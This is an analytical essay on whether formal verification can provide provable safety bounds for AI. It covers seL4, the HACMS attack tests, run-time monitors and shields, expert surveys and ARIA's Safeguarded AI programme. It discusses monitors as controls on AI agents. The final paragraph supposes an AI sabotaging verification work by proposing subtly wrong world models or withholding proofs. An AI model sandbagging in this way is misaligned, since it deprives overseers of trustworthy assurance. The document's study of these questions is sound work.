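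The most serious flaw was in the hardware. Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs on many processors read memory reserved for the kernel. CSIRO's *Crisis* reports that seL4 was affected and that the repair made it slower. The proof was still valid, but it assumed a processor without this flaw. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof that secrets don't leak also does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

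CompCert has a similar record. In 2011 researchers reported finding 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. The few in CompCert were all in a part not yet verified or in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

### Attacks on a verified drone and helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether proofs would stop skilled attackers. Its HACMS programme started with existing vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle's documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight.

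Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that it ignored every message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The attackers spent another six weeks with full access to the new code and found no way to break in.

In the next, harder test, the vehicles' mission computers now ran seL4, which kept the verified flight software apart from an ordinary Linux system that handled the camera. The organisers gave the attackers full administrator rights on the Linux system. The attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in flight, but the aircraft flew on normally. They couldn't break out of the Linux system on either vehicle. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

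The attackers failed for six weeks despite having every advantage the rules allowed, which is strong evidence that the proofs described the real machines well. It is still a test result, so a better attacker might have succeeded. The rules excluded physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Jamming the radio would also have worked, because the guarantee about messages covers only those that arrive.

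The proofs concern what the software does with its inputs. No one proved a limit on the helicopter's chance of crashing, which would have required a model of wind, engine wear and the pilot. Fisher and colleagues advise writing the code and its proof together, and not trying to verify everything. The first recommendation matches Dalrymple's proposal to train policies so that they can be checked. The second suggests a way to use a policy that nobody can check.

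### Proving the monitor instead of the network

The simplex architecture that Ammann recommended is an example of run-time assurance, in which a small, verified monitor lets a learned controller act only while a simple backup could still keep the machine safe.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a staircase at speed *v*, and the monitor checks it every *T* seconds. The robot can accelerate by at most *a*, and the backup brakes at rate *b*. The monitor allows the network to choose the next action only if the distance to the edge is at least

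*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

The first two terms are the farthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, with checks every 0.2 seconds, acceleration of at most 0.5 metres per second squared and braking at 1, the sum is 0.29 metres. The monitor brakes if the robot is any closer than this.

The proof is a short induction. Suppose the robot can stop in time at one check. Either the monitor brakes and the robot stops in time, or the monitor lets the network act, in which case the formula ensures that the robot can still stop in time at the next check. The proof holds whatever the network chooses, even if the network has a trillion parameters or is malicious. The model needs only distance and speed, even in a cluttered house, so this design reduces the difficulty posed by a rich environment as well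 as by a large network.

With the monitor, safety depends on the sensors and the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot may need 0.36 metres to stop from 0.6 metres per second, but the monitor has left it only 0.18 metres. The monitor would also keep the robot safe if the network always steered it towards the stairs, but the robot would never clean anything.

In reinforcement learning, researchers often call such a monitor a shield. In a probabilistic shield, a model checker computes, for each action, the lowest probability of an accident that any later behaviour could achieve, and the shield blocks the action if that probability is too high. As with the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk over many actions.

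The Little Bird flew with a monitor of this kind. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers added a geofence, which overrides the other software when the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. They proved the geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In a demonstration, neither malware installed by a rogue maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave the area.

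Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar final check for ACAS X, which would replace any advice outside the proved safe regions. In 2015, they were discussing this and two other uses of the regions with the system's developers. But any monitor must also be able to enforce its decisions, and collision-avoidance systems for airliners can't do this because they only advise the pilot. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS's advice.

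For a general-purpose AI model, a monitor could enforce limits on actions that pass through a narrow interface. If every payment an agent makes has to go through one small program, engineers can prove that the agent never spends more than $100 a day without analysing the model. They can't do the same for the medical advice or computer code that the model writes, because the monitor would need a formal test for whether the advice is harmful or the code is dangerous. It would often also need a safe backup for when it blocks an output, and refusing to answer is not always safe for someone who needs urgent help.

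## Expert judgement: surveys, reviews and funding decisions

No one appears to have published a survey of experts on whether the feasibility hypothesis is true. But researchers have asked specialists which areas of AI safety deserve money, and several people who know Dalrymple's plan well have said what they think of it. ARIA, the British funding agency, has also had to decide how to spend £59 million on a programme that grew out of the plan.

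### What 53 specialists thought worth funding

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, report how 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Respondents picked the subjects they knew and marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
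- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25. The table shows the five highest scores, with the number of people who gave each rating in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
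| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Formal verification is not among the top ten areas, six of which concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues note that respondents favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work. In its summary of the *Expert Survey*, IAPS, the think tank that ran it, recommends funding such tests, oversight tools and research on groups of interacting agents.

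The ranking deserves little weight because so few people rated each area. The 53 respondents gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have dropped to 18.4, taking it out of the top five. Only about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part. Most invitees had written key papers in the listed areas, so many respondents were probably rating their own field.

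The two statements also measure something other than feasibility. The first is about how much good a solution would do if someone found it, so a respondent who was sure that nobody will ever prove a useful bound on a capable AI system could still give verification a 5. The second covers progress within two years with $10 million in funding. A respondent who expected the hypothesis to come true after ten years and a billion dollars might give it a 1. Finally, respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI agents had verified an operating system.

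### Two field-wide agendas

Formal verification is rated more highly when the question is about security. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) ranks "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor, and that coding agents could make proofs easy enough to produce for wide use. It accepts that proofs cannot remove every risk, because people can only prove what they can define. But securing each part of a system this way leaves an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit.

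That is a good argument for partial proofs, and it does not depend on the feasibility hypothesis, because such proofs are about the software around an agent, not what the agent will try.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on after a meeting in May. The three priorities highlighted in its executive summary are preventing and preparing for misuse, making openly released models safer, and finding tests and controls that work on AI systems that resist oversight. The summary does not mention formal verification. The main report has a section called "Verification", but there the word means assessing whether a system works as specified, including by having testers attack groups of AI agents.

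The omission is notable because Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, all sat on the steering committee. Đorđe Žikelić, whose certificates for random environments come closest to the hypothesis, is listed as a contributor. A consensus document contains what everyone involved can accept as urgent, and this one responds to a year of rising misuse, so omitting an uncertain long-term approach doesn't mean rejecting it. The omission does suggest that even sympathetic experts are not telling governments to count on proofs soon.

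### Proofs about the infrastructure

Some of the most confident recent judgements concern the computers and software that AI runs on, rather than the behaviour of the models. In June 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study examines whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs".

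*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the Keystone project's plan to build software that serves language models to many customers, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. The same graphics processor may handle questions from a hospital and a bank at the same time. A flaw in the serving software could show one customer's data to the other, and a proof could rule out such a flaw. But the proof would cover only the software, so it would still be valid if the model gave the hospital dangerous advice and the software delivered it unchanged.

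Geoffrey Irving, one of the RAND study's authors, is an AI safety researcher known for proposing debates between AI systems as a way to supervise them. In June 2026 he made three predictions about verified systems and gave each a probability above 80% by the end of 2027:

- verified versions of clang and gcc, two widely used compilers;
- Linux without memory errors;
- an entire verified chip.

These are bold forecasts. The verified compiler CompCert is far smaller than gcc. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as xv6, the teaching operating system that Claude agents verified.

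Irving's caveat about specifications written by AI matters more for some of his predictions than for others. "No memory errors" means much the same for every program, so people can check that requirement once and reuse it. A compiler's specification has to describe fully what each program in the language should do, which is much more work to review.

Progress since June favours the Linux prediction most. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs by running software on many unusual inputs. The proofs are about the compiled code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, roughly seven times the length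 of the original proof for the seL4 kernel. Length is a poor measure of what a proof establishes, since machine-written proofs are long-winded, but no human team could have produced these in a reasonable time.

If all three predictions come true, they will be strong evidence that AI can do most of the search for proofs, which is one part of the feasibility hypothesis. They will not show that anyone can bound the behaviour of a neural policy in an uncertain environment, because none of them involves a trained network or a probability of failure.

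### Reviewers of the plan and the robot factory

Few people have judged the hypothesis itself, and most of them had discussed it with Dalrymple in person. The most specific criticism is in a later review of the 2023 explanation. The reviewer named three core disagreements with the plan: the feasibility hypothesis and the broader idea of proving the properties that matter, whether people would have enough computing power to use an accurate enough world model, and whether developers would accept the cost of the whole approach.

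The reviewer took a factory that makes robots as a test case, and thought it quite implausible that anyone could build and run one that was provably safe by Dalrymple's method. Yet such a factory is about the least that people would want from very capable AI. The reviewer also asked about household robots, and about software and physical products that AI designs and people then use. Dalrymple had offered more specific ideas in conversation than the 2023 explanation contains, but they had not changed the reviewer's mind much.

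Some of the factory's safety looks provable. A verified monitor could stop any machine before a person came within reach, and engineers can thoroughly test the sensors and brakes the monitor relies on. Adding up a separate bound for each decision would not work. If 500 machines each make one decision per second, they make about 16 billion decisions a year. Keeping the total chance of a serious accident below 1% would then require every bound to be below about 1 in 1.6 trillion, which no world model could support.

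Proving things about the factory's products is much harder. A robot built there may have a design flaw or a hidden function that an untrustworthy AI designer added, and it will work in places that the factory's world model doesn't describe. To prove that the factory does no serious harm, the world model would have to include all those places. People could instead restrict the factory to designs they had approved, much as Omohundro suggested for DNA synthesisers, but they would lose most of the benefit of having a very capable AI design the robots. The reviewer's example is therefore a strong objection to the ambitious form of the plan, but only a weak one to proving things about machines on a factory floor.

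Part of the disagreement was about AI progress. The reviewer said Dalrymple was much more optimistic about getting useful work out of existing systems. They seem to have differed over whether AI built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year at more than a tenth of normal productivity. The reviewer doubted it, and added that proving things about GPT-4 would not be much easier than proving them about a smarter model. The verification competitions support this last point, since the difficulty there came from the size and structure of the networks.

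The favourable assessments are more cautious than they are reputed to be. Nate Soares doubted that Dalrymple's technical ideas would succeed, but thought him unusual in having such ideas at all, and in having a plan that people might be able to carry out if the ideas proved right. Soares was enthusiastic about one narrow part of the technical machinery, which he thought might work and which people could test separately. The rest of the plan did not particularly convince him, partly because he had not studied it closely.

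Another supporter, who had spent more than 20 hours in two months discussing the plan with Dalrymple, gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to ever-larger language models within a couple of years. Dalrymple put the chance of the whole plan working at about 30%. So the people most in favour of the plan thought it would probably not work in time, but backed it because they thought the other options were worse.

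Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped write the 2023 explanation, looked back at it about two years later. He still considered the plan the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the most dangerous period of AI development, and do so fairly democratically. He judged that the plan was on track politically but not technically, and would probably not be ready in time. His main worry was the lack of prototypes. He also saw a fallback in which developers give up formal proof and use ordinary software engineering to build AI systems that people can at least understand.

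Opinions about the wider field are similarly divided. The position paper *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) argues that nobody has a principled understanding of when or why current models fail, and that formal methods can supply one, for instance by proving that a trained model has a given safety property. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of a portfolio but warns against claiming too much for it. One of his reasons is that a proof about a harmless question-answering tool might not cover the agent that anyone can make from it by repeatedly asking for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

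### What ARIA set out to do

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical test of Dalrymple's ideas. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director and runs until the end of 2027. The original aim was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme would then use that success to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that can verify that the AI's outputs are safe.

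| Part of the 2024 programme | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop the AI that would use these tools | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Applications | safeguarded AI for fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms | first-phase projects continued; ARIA dropped the planned second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

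The machine-learning strand accounted for almost a third of the budget. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then give the £18 million to one organisation with strong governance and security. Applications for this second stage were about to close when Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody.

Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He had wanted a dedicated team to develop the abilities the programme needed, but now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of them soon without ARIA's help. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping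 the selection at once, he quickly agreed.

The programme had concentrated on controlling physical systems, but he now wanted its tools to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control centres. He gave two reasons for the change. AI was changing society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and developers in computing find out quickly whether something works. He also expected AI systems to take on longer and more complex research projects by themselves, and wanted tools that would let people oversee that work closely. As evidence that verified software can be secure, he pointed to HACMS, the DARPA programme that produced the verified drone and helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was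 about to become ARIA's chief executive.

Later, ARIA also dropped the planned call for projects on physical systems, and its programme page gives a reason unrelated to mathematics. The call was meant to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that would be much safer than an open-ended chat service. It assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, since a safer service does little good if anyone can use those models. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption false.

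### The thesis of May 2026

Dalrymple then moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. Under Ammann's thesis, the £18 million goes to tooling instead. Ammann's second reason for the change of direction is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with secure software.

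The tooling money pays for three main kinds of work. Theorists are designing a common language in which engineers can combine models of software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Programmers are building a database that many AI agents can use in parallel and that can require a valid proof before accepting a new entry. Others are designing ways for people to review the specifications and assumptions, because mistakes there can go unnoticed once AI writes the proofs.

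Ammann's goals still include the kind of bound that Dalrymple described in 2022. She wants specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, certificates for neural controllers, and world models in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The toolkit should handle both finite and continuous sets of states. She proposes applying the tools, as they mature, to systems including power grids, medical devices and robots that work near people.

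According to ARIA's funding page, teams can currently apply for money to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. This work does not require a bound on what a learned policy does. Keystone is one of the funded projects. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The attacks are a sensible addition because they can expose wrong assumptions that a proof checker would not detect.

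One older project comes closer to the original aim. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and looked for the most promising uses of safeguarded AI. The team is now working with companies to test its ideas. Supply chains are a reasonable choice because their flows can be measured and their physics is mostly predictable, though shortages and panic buying depend on how people behave.

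### Did automation arrive early, or did the bounds slip?

ARIA says the programme changed because AI had solved one of the programme's problems ahead of schedule, and the evidence for this is good. Dalrymple wrote in the discussion of his plan that the search for proofs would need AI heuristics that did not yet exist. Within a year of the cancellation, general-purpose models had verified an operating system and proved security properties of more than a hundred libraries. A specialised team with £18 million would probably have spent much of that time falling behind these models.

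The less flattering reading is that ARIA put off the central question. General-purpose models have become very good at writing proofs, but that does not mean they can train a policy that is both capable and easy to check, and the verification experiments suggest that easily checked policies often perform worse than ordinary ones. The cancelled call on physical systems would have produced some direct evidence, such as a controller for part of a power grid with a proved limit on the chance of a blackout. Without it, the largest programme devoted to the idea is less likely to find out whether such a bound is possible for a useful system.

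Both readings are right, because they concern different clauses of the hypothesis. The pivot is evidence that AI can do the proof search. It is little evidence either way about whether people can bound a policy in a rich environment, because ARIA attributed the pivot to timing, politics and security and did not report that anyone had tried and failed. It is evidence against the last clause, that the method would arrive early enough for decision-makers to prefer it. When the people running the programme say that agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, they are in effect lowering their estimate of that clause, despite a strong incentive to be optimistic about it.

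A funder's decision is uncertain evidence of feasibility. Dalrymple was judging his own idea, which makes his explanation of the pivot less reliable than an outsider's would be. But cancelling almost a third of a budget days before a deadline is embarrassing, and few directors would do it unless they believed their reasons. The decision was also about where the next £18 million would do most good, and a funder can move money out of a sound project because someone else is about to pay for it.

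Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, an issue the hypothesis was supposed to avoid. A small checker can protect a proof from an untrustworthy AI, but she writes that how much help people get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An AI could deliberately obstruct the work by proposing subtly wrong world models, or by not producing proofs it could have found, without ever getting a false proof past the checker. Ammann also leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. If that call covers physical systems, the teams will have at most a year before the programme ends.
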